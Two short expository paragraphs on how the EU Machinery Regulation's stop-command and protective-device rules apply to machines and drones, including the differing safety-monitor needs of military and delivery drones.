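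The Machinery Regulation requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command, and that protective devices either stay fully effective or give a stop command. These requirements are almost always right for a saw or a press, but they also mean that an attacker who can disturb a protective device can halt production. To reduce this risk, a manufacturer may make the device harder to disturb but may not let the machine ignore it.

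Military and civilian designers may disagree about whose commands the safety layer should accept. The HACMS researchers let an authorised user crash the aircraft on purpose, but the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to prevent operators from changing settings in ways that could create a hazard. A company that sells the same drone technology to an army and to a parcel service may therefore need two versions of the monitor, and must prevent anyone from installing the military version on the delivery drone.
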